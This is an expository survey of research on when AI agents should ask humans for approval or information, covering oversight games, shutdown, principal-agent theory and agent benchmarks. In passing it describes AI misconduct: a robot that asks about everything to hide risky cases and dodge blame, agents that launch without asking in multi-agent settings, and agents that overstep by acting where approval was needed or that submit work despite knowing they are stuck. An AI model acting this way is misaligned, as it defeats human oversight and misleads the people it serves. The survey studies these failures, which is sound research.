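V^π(s₀) − V^σ(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A^σ(s, a)],

where s₀ is the starting situation. The average is over the actions π takes and the situations it visits, with later visits counting for less. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) gives a short proof. If r_t is the payoff at step t, the expected advantage at that step is the average of r_t + γV^σ(s_{t+1}) − V^σ(s_t). When we multiply each of these by γ^t and add them up, every V^σ term cancels with its neighbour except the one for s₀. What remains is the total payoff of π minus V^σ(s₀).

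The situations are those the new policy visits, not those the baseline visits. If the robot acted on the first pick and asked about the second only when the rack was still sound, it would ask the second question 80% of the time, so that question would contribute −0.8 instead of −1.

The lemma extends the single-round formula to repeated decisions. The gain over always acting is still a sum over the cases in which the AI asks, but the correction gain now includes everything that follows from the correction. For example, a company that scored each of the operator's orders only by its effect on the current pick would record a loss of 7 for the order that saved the rack.

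### A safe policy with the least oversight

Overman and Bayati use the lemma to bound how much an overseer can harm the AI's original task. The AI and the overseer share a reward that falls by λ for each unsafe action, and also falls when the AI asks or the overseer stands ready to oversee. The designer must specify which actions are unsafe, but doesn't need to know what the AI was originally trained to maximise.

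Their Theorem 2 concerns pairs of policies that never lead to an unsafe action from a given start. If the two sides use the safe pair with the lowest expected cost of asking and overseeing, neither can lower that cost by changing its own policy, unless the change makes an unsafe action possible. This follows because a safe pair never incurs λ, so its reward is minus the cost of asking and overseeing. Any change that improved the reward and kept the pair safe would therefore produce a safe pair with a lower cost, contradicting the choice of the lowest-cost pair. The theorem assumes that a safe pair exists, so it doesn't help when the human has no safe correction to offer.

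In practice, a system that learns from rewards may accept some danger to save on questions. A separate result in the appendix shows how large λ has to be to prevent this. If every unsafe pair of policies has at least a probability p of causing a violation, it is enough that

λ > (c_ask + c_ov) / [(1 − γ)p].

With penalties of 0.1 each and a γ of 0.99, λ must exceed 20/p, so a λ of 50 is enough only if p is above 0.4. This bound on λ is slightly too low, because the proof gives every violation full weight while the reward discounts later ones. If violations can happen as late as step t, λ must be larger by a factor of 1/γ^t.

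Theorem 3 covers the original task. Suppose each correction, followed by a return to the AI's original policy, lowers the expected total on that task by at most ε. Every advantage in the lemma is then at least −ε, and so is their average, which means that the total loss is at most

ε/(1 − γ).

When γ is 0.99, the bound is 100ε. It allows for the human correcting the AI at every step. If the human corrected the AI in only a quarter of the situations, weighted as in the lemma, the loss would be at most 25ε.

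The bound helps little if the human's only correction is to switch the AI off, because in this game the AI then stays off. For an AI that earns 1 per step, switching off loses future earnings worth 100, so ε would have to be 100. Overman and Bayati note that the bound covers shutdown only where shutting down is close to the best choice.

### Two tests of the Oversight Game

Overman and Bayati first tried the game on the lava grid. They had trained the agent to follow dirt paths to a goal, then put lava across its route in three places without retraining it. The simulated overseer had no information about the goal, and its only correction was a random move that didn't enter lava. The AI and the overseer learned separately, each adjusting its own policy to raise the shared reward, and each came to intervene on 28.2% of steps.

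Violations fell from about 15% to zero within the first half of training. The trained agent asks on its third step because continuing straight would eventually lead it into lava, while moving sideways onto the grass opens a safe path. Like the robot at its first pick, it asks early because of what it would face later.

The other test used 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, a collection of tasks in which AI assistants use email, payment services and other tools. In one, a user is hosting a party from 8 PM and asks the assistant to give everyone on the emailed invitation access to a smart lock. The assistant could misread the guest list, or it could get the end time for access wrong because the user hasn't given one. These mistakes have probabilities of 80% and 75%, and each has a penalty of 40.

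| Policy | Expected reward | Gain over always acting |
|---|---|---|
| Always acting | −32 | 0 |
| Asking at every step | −18 | +14 |
| Asking only at the two risky steps | about +11 | about +43 |

Overman and Bayati give +21 for the last row. To get that figure, they deduct 6 in total for asking and overseeing, but in their calculation for asking at every step, they deduct 6 each time. Deducting 6 each time in both calculations gives about +11 for the last row and leaves the ranking unchanged.

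Two copies of a language model with 30 billion parameters, one acting as the AI and the other as the "human", were trained on 114 of the scenarios and tested on the other 30. Over ten runs, the average reward on the test scenarios rose from about −20 to +8.4.

| | AI asks | "Human" oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Risky steps | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Safe steps | 3.9% | 2.7% |

Before training, both rates were already around 85% at risky steps and between 40% and 50% at safe ones, so the models mostly learned when asking or overseeing was unnecessary. Risk was also easy to recognise. The models' instructions were to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous, and the description of the step about the lock mentioned that the user had given no end time.

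No person took part in either test. In the tool-use scenarios, a question followed by oversight always led to a safe step, so the simulated human could not make the mistake that most of Anthropic's testers made, which was to approve something dangerous. The two models also started out identical and read almost the same prompts, which probably made it easier for them to agree on what was risky. The results show that two learners can coordinate on when to ask. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work.

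### Mistakes that cannot be undone

The agent on the grid learned to avoid lava by repeatedly walking into it during training. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that cannot safely learn this way because some mistakes are permanent. In the paper's "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which is which. If the rewards are 1 and 0 per step and γ is 0.99, guessing has an expected discounted return of 50, while asking someone who knows gives 100. One question is therefore worth up to 50, even if the agent never needs to ask another.

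Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor, who demonstrates what she would do. The agent remembers her answers and asks again only when it is considering an action she hasn't taken in a similar situation. They prove that, as the time available grows, the agent's average shortfall compared with the mentor approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The proof assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one situation is also fairly safe in similar ones, and that the agent can recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as she does.

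The agent may take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If describing a situation takes n numbers, the proof gives an upper bound on the share of steps where the agent asks a question, and this bound shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the total number of steps. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps when n is 1, and about four million times as many when n is 10. An agent might do much better than this worst case, but the proof gives no reason to expect that its questions will soon become rare in a complicated setting.

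## When the AI and the human value outcomes differently

So far, the warehouse robot and its operators have shared one payoff, so any question that helped one helped the other. But a company might train its robot to maximise something simpler, such as the number of items it picks. The robot may then act when an operator would have wanted it to ask, or ask her questions for reasons unrelated to her interests.

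### Two gains instead of one

Suppose the robot scores 100 for every fast grasp it carries out, whether or not the stack falls, and 0 when an operator stops it. Asking doesn't lower the robot's score. The operators' payoffs are as before, with asking subtracting 100 and oversight subtracting nothing. If the robot asks only about bad brackets, the operators gain an average of 96 over always acting. The robot loses 100 in the 15% of cases in which an operator stops it, so its average score falls by 15, and it would never ask if the choice were left to it.

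Now suppose the company also deducts 200 from the robot's score for any mishap that follows a grasp no operator approved. Mishaps happen in 0.30 × 0.9 = 27% of cases, so the robot loses an average of 54 if it always acts. If it always asks, the operators learn nothing from its questions, so they approve every grasp and the robot avoids the penalty.

| The company penalises | The robot asks | Operators' gain | Robot's gain |
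|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only about bad brackets | +96 | −15 |
| Unapproved mishaps | Only about bad brackets | +96 | +39 |
| Unapproved mishaps | Every time | −100 | +54 |

In the last row, the questions about sound brackets serve only to hide the bad ones.

The sum of the two gains is not a meaningful measure of welfare. If the company multiplied all the robot's scores by ten, the robot would behave exactly as before, but the total in the first row would change from +81 to −54.

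Tong's three-part formula still applies to each side separately, because it only measures how each outcome differs from always acting. Both sides use the same probabilities of asking and overseeing, but each has its own correction gain and costs. In the first row, corrections are worth +126 to the operators and −15 to the robot. In the last row, the robot's cost of asking is effectively negative, because approval removes a penalty.

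There is no longer a single best policy, and some results that depended on one fail. With a shared payoff, reducing the loss from each question could never lower the best achievable gain. Suppose the penalised robot loses 30 in idle time per question and must choose between the two asking rules in the table. It gains 30 by asking selectively and 24 by asking every time, so it asks selectively and the operators gain 96. If a faster approval screen cuts the robot's loss to 10 per question, it gains 36 by asking selectively and 44 by asking every time. The robot then switches to asking every time, and the operators lose 100.

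Randomising can now help one side too. At a loss of 10 per question, the robot can raise its gain from 44 to about 45 by asking about every bad bracket and a random 84% of the sound ones, which is just enough sound brackets to keep the operators from stopping anything.

### When acting more cannot hurt the human

Overman and Bayati give conditions under which an AI with its own payoff can safely decide to ask less. Their Theorem 1 covers an AI that switches from asking to acting in one situation while the human's policy stays the same. If the switch doesn't lower the AI's expected payoff, it doesn't lower the human's either.

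The theorem applies only to a *potential game*, in which one function, Φ, tracks the effect of every player's choices on that player's own payoff. When a single player changes policy, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ does. A standard example is a game in which people share facilities, such as roads, that work less well the more people use them. In any potential game, player i's expected payoff has the form

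Vᵢ = Φ + Uᵢ,

where Uᵢ depends only on what the other players do. The theorem also needs an "ask-burden" assumption, which says that the human's term, U_H, is at least as high when the AI acts as when it asks. In other words, she gets no benefit from being asked as such.

The proof has three steps:

1. The AI's switch doesn't affect U_AI, which depends only on the human's policy. Since the AI's payoff doesn't fall, Φ doesn't fall.
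2. The human's payoff changes by the change in Φ plus the change in U_H.
3. By the ask-burden assumption, U_H doesn't fall, so neither does her payoff.

Suppose acting instead of asking raises Φ by 1, but the human values being consulted for its own sake at 5. The assumption excludes cases like this, where the AI gains 1 by acting and the human loses 4.

Overman and Bayati extend the theorem to a series of such switches, each of which benefits the AI. The extension needs slightly more than they state, because the ask-burden assumption must then hold for the human's payoff from the starting point as well as from the situation where the AI makes the switch. Neither result covers an AI that starts asking more, so neither protects operators from the robot that asks every time to avoid blame.

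The theorem also requires a potential function, Φ. In a single round where the human bears the burden of overseeing whether or not the AI asks, as in the Oversight Game, Φ exists only if both sides value the correction equally. To see why, suppose the AI starts by acting and the human by trusting. The AI switches to asking, the human to overseeing, the AI back to acting and the human back to trusting. Each switch must change Φ by as much as it changes the payoff of the side that switches, and Φ ends where it began, so the four changes in payoff must add up to zero. The burdens of asking and overseeing cancel, even if they differ between the two sides, which leaves the human's gain from the correction minus the AI's. When the bracket is bad, stopping the grasp is worth +840 to an operator who minds and −100 to the robot, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

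If the AI and the human have identical rewards, both conditions hold automatically. Φ is their common expected payoff, and U_AI and U_H are zero. The theorem is then trivial, because anything that raises the AI's expected payoff raises the human's, which is the same quantity. Overman and Bayati used identical rewards in their main experiments.

They also describe a "strict-shutdown" protocol, in which the AI's and the human's rewards can differ. The human's only correction is to shut the AI down permanently, which is worth 0 to both. She bears the cost of asking, c_ask, and the AI bears no costs. Let v_AI and v_H be the values the AI and the human expect if the proposal goes ahead, and let w be the probability that she oversees. If the AI acts instead of asking, it gains w · v_AI and the human gains w · v_H + c_ask.

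The protocol assumes that v_H is at least as large as v_AI, so whenever acting is good for the AI, it is also good for the human. This follows from the two expressions without a potential function. Overman and Bayati's proof does assume a potential function, which would force v_AI and v_H to be equal in any situation that arises only once.

An AI with its own aims may well value a proposal more than the human does. If the bracket is bad and the operator always stops the grasp when asked, the robot that scores 100 per grasp gains 100 by not asking, while the operator loses 840 − 100 = 740.

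### How much disagreement the guarantee allows

Overman and Bayati prove two weaker results for payoffs that nearly agree. Suppose the AI's and the human's expected payoffs never differ by more than δ, whatever policies they follow. One result is that if the AI gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking, the human gains too. The margin is 2δ because the payoffs can differ by δ in one direction when the AI acts and by δ in the other when it asks. For example, if δ is 50, the human gains at least 20 when the AI gains 120, but could lose up to 20 when the AI gains 80.

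This is of little use in the warehouse. When an operator who minds lets a bad grasp pass after a question, the robot receives 100 and she receives −940, so δ is at least 1,040. The robot would have to gain more than 2,080 by acting, but a grasp is worth only 100 to it.

The other result assumes that each side's reward at every step is a shared part plus a private part between −κ and +κ. If the AI doesn't lose by switching from asking to acting, the human loses at most

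4κ/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor. Over the whole future, a private part can add or subtract at most κ/(1 − γ). The proof compares two policies for each of two players, so this amount enters four times.

The following table shows the bound when the human's reward is between 0 and 1 per step.

| Discount factor (γ) | Most she could receive in total | Bound on her loss, κ = 0.01 | Bound on her loss, κ = 0.1 |
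|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 4 | 40 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 40 | 400 |

The bound is 4% or 40% of her total in every row. But it concerns the AI's behaviour in a single situation, and when γ is 0.999, even a private part of 1% allows a loss worth 40 full steps. If the switch affected only the current step, the same argument would limit her loss to 4κ, or 0.04 of a step. The bound is loose because it covers the case where failing to ask a single time changes everything that follows. Once κ reaches 0.25, it no longer rules out any loss.

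### Losing control or losing information

Economists have long studied a similar problem, in which a principal, such as a manager, depends on a better-informed agent with different aims. The principal can let the agent decide and lose some control, or ask for advice and decide herself. Foerster and Habermacher write that asking for advice loses information, because an agent with different aims has a reason to slant the advice.

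The standard model of such advice comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982). For example, suppose a project's ideal budget is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Only the adviser knows the figure, and he wants the manager to spend 10 more than that. The manager's loss is the square of the gap between the actual and ideal budgets.

If she delegates, he overspends by 10 and she loses 100. If she believed exact figures, he would add 10 to each, so his reports have to be vague to be credible. The most he can credibly tell her is whether the ideal budget is above or below 30. She then spends 65 or 15, the midpoints of the two ranges. He has no reason to lie, because when the ideal is exactly 30 he wants 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Her average loss is about 308, roughly three times her loss under delegation.

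| Adviser's bias | Loss if she delegates | Loss if she takes advice and decides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 159 |
| 10 | 100 | 308 |
| 20 | 400 | 608 |
| 27 | 729 | 833 (advice is useless) |
| 30 | 900 | 833 (advice is useless) |

In *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, Dessein (2002) shows more generally that the principal should delegate unless the conflict of interest is large relative to her uncertainty. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually leaves her worse off than delegating fully, unless the conflict is extreme. This is awkward for human oversight, because a person with an off switch has something close to a veto.

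Later work describes exceptions. According to *Informational control and organizational design*, taking advice can be better than delegating if the principal can limit how precise the expert's information is. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds a similar result when the advice passes through an intermediary with the opposite bias. The principal can also share control. *Strategic control and strategic communication* (Alonso, 2009) finds that giving the agent control of one of two complementary activities can make his advice about the other more informative.

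Approving or refusing a proposal is a simpler decision than setting a budget. For such decisions, *Accept or Reject* finds that informative advice to an uninformed principal produces the same outcome as delegation. Suppose a project's value to a manager is equally likely to be anything from −50 to +50, and her adviser values every project 20 more than she does. He recommends the 70% of projects worth more than −20 to her. These are worth +15 to her on average, so she accepts them all, as he would have done if she had delegated. Either way, she receives an average of 0.7 × 15 = 10.5 per project. If reading each recommendation takes time, she should delegate.

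Unlike the manager in these examples, who has no information of her own, a warehouse operator knows whether she minds the harm. A decision that depends on her answer can be better than anything the robot could choose alone. When the AI is mildly biased, this private knowledge can make a yes-or-no question worth asking.

### Paying to check what the agent says

Someone who can check a claim doesn't have to trust the motives behind it. In the earlier example, inspecting a bracket costs 40 and saves an operator who minds the harm an average of 252. If operators can also stop a grasp without waiting for a question, the gain averaged over both types of operator is 0.5 × (252 − 40) = 106, regardless of how the company scores the robot. But checking everything is practical only when there are few options or each check costs little.

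*Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must choose one of n options. An agent knows what every option is worth to her but has his own preferences and may lie. She can consult him for a fee, and she can pay to inspect any option or choose one without inspecting it.

They show that inspecting without the agent's help can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. Suppose there are 100 options, each worth 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and each inspection costs 0.02. An inspection costs twice the expected value of an option, so without the agent the human does best to pick at random, for an expected payoff of 0.01. If consulting the agent is free, the human can ask it for one proposal, inspect that option and accept it only if it is worth 1. At least one option is worth 1 with probability 63%, so the human's expected payoff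 is at least 0.61 after the cost of the inspection.

Always inspecting the agent's proposal can be just as bad. If each option is worth 1 or 0 with equal probability and each inspection subtracts 1 from the payoff, this policy never yields more than 0, while picking an option without looking yields 0.5 on average.

When consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple policies always achieves at least a third of the best payoff any policy can guarantee. In one, the principal picks the option with the highest average value, A, without inspecting it. In the other, she inspects a single proposal and accepts it if its value minus the inspection cost exceeds a threshold she announced in advance. With a suitable threshold, this second policy yields at least B/2, where B is the payoff she would expect if she knew every value and had to inspect only the option she chose. Hajiaghayi and colleagues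 prove that no policy can guarantee more than A + B against every possible agent. If the better simple policy yields M, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so the best payoff any policy can guarantee is at most 3M.

The guarantee weakens if consulting the agent carries a fee. For a similar pair of policies, the factor rises from 3 to 4 when the fee is a quarter of B, and to 7 when it is 40% of B. Hajiaghayi and colleagues leave open whether any constant factor is possible for some moderately large fees. They also assume that the principal can commit to her rule in advance, but a reviewer may find it hard to keep to the rule when a proposal just misses the threshold.

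### Several AI agents with one overseer

With more than one AI, asking can fail even if everyone has the same payoff. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) consider agents that share the human's payoff but disagree about what their actions are worth.

They begin with a single agent whose belief about its action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The human makes mistakes according to the smooth curve from the original Off-Switch Game, with error parameter β. The agent should ask exactly when

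|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

In the main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop any campaign whose agent asks first. Each agent thinks its own campaign is worth 0.48 on average and the other's −0.48. With σ and β both equal to 1, the limit is 0.5. Since 0.48 is below this limit, either agent would ask if the other's campaign were off.

If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, and the payoff is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂, where u₁ and u₂ are the campaigns' separate values. If the second agent launches without asking, the first agent's campaign adds 0.4 × (u₁ − u₂) to the payoff, which the first agent expects to be 0.4 × 0.96 = 0.384. The variance is 0.32, so the limit for asking falls to 0.16. The expected gain is above this limit, so the first agent launches too. If it asked, the manager might run only the second campaign, which the first agent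 expects to do badly.

The second agent reasons in the same way, and the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomises is for both to launch without asking. Their expected payoffs are then −0.10 and +0.10, although each would expect about 0.4 if both asked. Both asking is unstable because the first agent can raise its expected payoff from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching instead, and the second agent then prefers to launch as well.

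This cannot happen if the payoff from running both campaigns is the sum of their separate values. Each campaign then adds the same amount whatever the other agent does, so agents that would ask when alone also ask together, however many there are. But even a small departure from that sum can change the result. Suppose running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, and an agent values its own at 0.40. If the other agent acts without asking, the first agent's campaign adds 0.55, which is above the limit of 0.5, so it also acts without asking.

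The breakdown also depends on the manager making mistakes. If she always chose the best option left to her, neither agent could do better by launching without asking, whatever it believed about the other's campaign.

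## How well AI agents choose when to ask

The warehouse robot can always tell when a bracket is bad, so it never misses the right moment to ask, but an agent built on a language model first has to notice that it is missing information. Most tests of this skill hide information from the agent, let it ask for what is missing, and compare its results with those it gets when it has everything from the start.

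### Noticing what is missing

In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming tasks that leading models could usually solve and added three to five gaps to each. Half the tasks were software repairs and half were database queries. One query required the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Other gaps were ambiguous or contradictory instructions, and many became apparent only after the agent had started work.

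The agent could question a simulated human, a language model that supplied the missing fact if the question addressed a planted gap and otherwise replied "irrelevant question". A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the success rate with questions nearly equals the gain over always acting, before subtracting anything for the human's time.

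| Model and task | Solved with full information | Solved when it has to ask | Gaps found | Questions that addressed a gap | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, queries | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, queries | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, queries | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
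| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |

The scoring is strict because an agent has to close every gap to solve the task. If it found each of four gaps independently with probability 0.61, it would find all four in only 14% of single attempts. It would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to Claude Opus 4.6's result on queries.

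The last column combines recall R, the share of gaps the agent found, with precision P, the share of its questions that addressed a gap:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps in a task by asking 50 questions, with a precision of 8%, has an Ask-F1 of only 14.5%. Ask-F1 therefore discourages agents from asking about everything, but it doesn't measure how much they gain by asking. Suppose a task has four gaps. One agent asks two questions and closes two gaps, and another asks eight and closes all four. Both have an Ask-F1 of 67%. If each closed gap adds 100 points and each question subtracts 10, the first agent gains 180 points and the second 320. If each question subtracts 40, the first gains 120 and the second 80.

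The models failed in different ways. The GPT models seldom noticed that anything was missing. Gemini asked broad questions about the database queries. Claude often noticed, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment problems, it wrote that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do far better. In early December 2026, the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page had Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 80%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77% and Grok 4.7 with 76%. Claude Opus 4.6 had 38% and GPT-5.4 had 10%. Claude Opus 4.6 had only 24% in the original results, so the testing has probably changed as well, but Claude Fable 5.2 leads it by 39 points in the same ranking. The best models now solve about as many of these tasks by asking for missing information as Claude Opus 4.6 solved when it was given all the information.

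Training can improve how well a model chooses when to ask. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding each question that addressed a gap, penalising irrelevant questions, and adding a final reward for the share of gaps found. Scale AI reports that the model's Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on queries and 17 on software. Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. Instructions alone may not be enough. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), Li, Wu and Meng found that models given only prompts, without training, either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information.

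### Facts that change the plan

Every gap planted in HiL-Bench's tasks affects the result. In ordinary work, many unknown facts make no difference, and by Good's theorem asking about them has no value. Zhou (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, tested whether agents can tell which unknown facts matter. In 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses, an operator held facts that the agent lacked. Optimisation software identified which of these facts would change the best plan, and Zhou added similarly worded facts that would not.

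Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. They were therefore only slightly better at choosing what to ask than an agent that doesn't consider what the answer could change. Without the missing facts, 58% to 98% of the models' first plans were unworkable, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts.

### Asking for permission

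An agent may know all the facts and still need approval. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) contains 156 short scenarios about whether to ask for approval. In one, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent could move a file to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, or delete it permanently.

Three computer science students judged whether an agent should act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse in each scenario. Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, then chose among the same four options. Depending on the model, they acted in 20% to 59% of the cases where most students would not have, and did not act in 19% to 29% of the cases where most students would have. All three students agreed on only about half of the scenarios, so some of these differences are matters of taste.

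All ten models asked less often when they had to carry out tasks with simulated tools than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of its judgments but in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. Pochampally can't say what caused the drop because the two tests differed in several ways. When carrying out tasks, for example, the models had to think of the action themselves, and the instructions didn't mention permission. Still, a company that only tests its agent by asking what it would do may overestimate how often it will ask.

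The three models that Pochampally tested with explicit written rules followed them with 97% to 100% accuracy. A company can therefore get an agent to ask in particular cases by listing them. Choosing the cases is harder. In Yan's experiment, more overreach got through when participants wrote rules than when they approved each action themselves.

### Limiting the number of questions

*Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the gain, because it also measures the burden on the user. Eight models handled customer-service tasks in four areas, such as airline bookings and online shopping. A language model played the customer and revealed preferences only when asked. The burden of each question was one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. A second language model rated both. Two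 human annotators compared conversations with equal numbers of questions. In 75% of the cases where they saw a difference, they found the conversation with the higher calculated burden more tiring.

Limiting agents to one, two or three questions reduced the demand on the overseer's attention by 73%, 52% and 36%. The agents kept 86% to 94% of the task reward they earned with unlimited questions, but they would have earned much of that reward without asking anything. They kept only 49%, 71% and 80% of the reward that unlimited questions added over always acting.

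Based on these averages, allowing unlimited questions added about 13.9 points of reward out of 100 and used about 4.3 units of attention per task. We can use these figures to estimate the gain over always acting for users who place different values on their attention.

| Limit on questions | Reward added | Attention used | Gain if a unit is worth 1 point | Gain if worth 3 | Gain if worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
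| One | 6.8 | 1.2 | +5.6 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| Two | 9.9 | 2.1 | +7.8 | +3.7 | −0.5 |
| Three | 11.1 | 2.8 | +8.3 | +2.8 | −2.7 |
| None | 13.9 | 4.3 | +9.6 | +0.9 | −7.7 |

An agent serves customers best by asking freely if they are patient and only once if they are in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues estimate that limiting the agent's questions becomes worthwhile when each unit of attention is valued at about two points of reward.

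The averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 each gained more than seven points of reward per unit of attention, while no other model gained more than 3.3. On telephone and internet support, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per task and gained 5.5 points, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. A single limit for all models would therefore be too loose for some and too tight for others.

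Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the attention their questions required by only 16%. A fixed limit controls the number of questions but not their quality, so Zhang and colleagues also had agents check each question against a record of what the customer had already told them. At the same limits, this reduced the attention required by a further 13% with little loss of reward. A similar check without the record made the questions worse.

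### When in a task to ask

A correct answer is less useful if the agent has already done work based on a wrong assumption. To measure how quickly an answer loses value, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed a piece of information from the instructions for 84 tasks and supplied it at a set point in the agent's work. The agents could not ask, so the results depend only on timing. The table shows how often they succeeded at least once in three attempts on tasks that use online tools.

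| What was missing | Never supplied | Supplied after 10% of the work | After 30% | After 50% | After 70% | After 90% | Supplied at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| An input, such as which data to use | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |

If success is worth 1,000 points and each question subtracts 100, asking about the goal after 10% of the work gains a net 280 points (380 − 100) compared with carrying on without asking. Asking the same question halfway through loses a net 60. Getting an answer about inputs when the work is nearly finished seems to do harm, perhaps because the agent disrupts what it has already done. Some of these averages cover few tasks.

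Gulati and colleagues conclude that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none, but their results for software repair contradict this. When the missing information was a rule the repair had to follow, agents succeeded 56% of the time without it and 68% of the time when they received it after doing 90% of the work. Finished work may be easier to adapt to a new rule than to a new goal.

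They also recorded when models asked questions unprompted in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of its sessions, first asking halfway through on average, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If clarifying a goal loses its value as quickly in office work as in the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually asked about goals too late. All three models are now several generations old, and nobody has repeated the timing test on the top-ranked models on HiL-Bench.

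### How accurate an agent must be to skip the question

An agent needs to know whether its guess is good enough to act on. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) studies this problem in a simulated robot arm that has just failed at a task, for instance by dropping an object. The robot can act on its own diagnosis of the cause or ask a person.

Let p be the probability that the robot's diagnosis is right. The correct repair costs 1. A wrong diagnosis leads to a wrong repair, which costs 10, followed by the correct one. Acting therefore has an expected cost of

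p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11 = 11 − 10p.

A question costs 3. The simulated person names the true cause 80% of the time, gives an unhelpful answer 15% of the time, which leaves the robot with its own diagnosis, and names a wrong cause 5% of the time. Asking has an expected cost of

3 + 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × (11 − 10p) + 0.05 × 11 = 6 − 1.5p.

The gain from asking is the difference, 5 − 8.5p, which is positive when p is below 5/8.5, or about 0.588.

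| Robot's accuracy (p) | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 7.0 | 5.4 | +1.6 |
| 80% | 3.0 | 4.8 | −1.8 |

The threshold rises to 0.82 if the penalty for asking a question is 1 and falls to 0.24 if the penalty is 6. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna then tested six open models that can interpret images, each with 7 to 16 billion parameters. From camera images, the two models they studied most closely diagnosed about 32% of dropped objects correctly, so these models should have asked when the penalty for asking was 1 or 3 and acted when it was 6 or 10. None of the six adjusted to the penalty in this way. Qwen2.5-VL always asked, and Llama 3.2 asked 19% to 29% of the time, even when the penalty was low. Pathak and Krishna did not test larger models, which may do better.

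### Confidence, evidence and a fixed rule

The simplest policy is to always ask about a type of failure if the robot's measured accuracy on that type is below 0.588, and otherwise never ask. A robot might do better by asking only when it is unsure, but only if it is wrong more often when it is unsure.

Suppose a robot is right half the time and reports confidence in half of its diagnoses. If each question subtracts 3 from the payoff, the fixed rule is to ask every time, for an average gain of 5 − 8.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The next table uses invented accuracies to compare this rule with asking only when the robot is unsure.

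| Accuracy when confident | Accuracy when unsure | Gain from asking only when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 2.50 |
| 70% | 30% | 1.23 |
| 55% | 45% | 0.59 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 30% | 70% | −0.48 |

Only the first two rows beat the fixed rule. In the third, the robot's confidence predicts errors slightly, but even its confident diagnoses are right less than 58.8% of the time, so it should ask about those too.

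Most of the models Pathak and Krishna tested resembled the lower rows. When diagnosing from images why an object was dropped, Qwen2.5-VL reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 every time, and Cosmos-Reason2 reported 100 every time, even when it answered that it couldn't determine the cause. An ideal policy would ask only when the diagnosis was wrong. Asking based on confidence achieved none of the improvement this policy would make over the fixed rule for three models, and 8% of it for a fourth. For Pixtral, it achieved 56% when Pathak and Krishna used the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer, but the confidence Pixtral stated didn't help.

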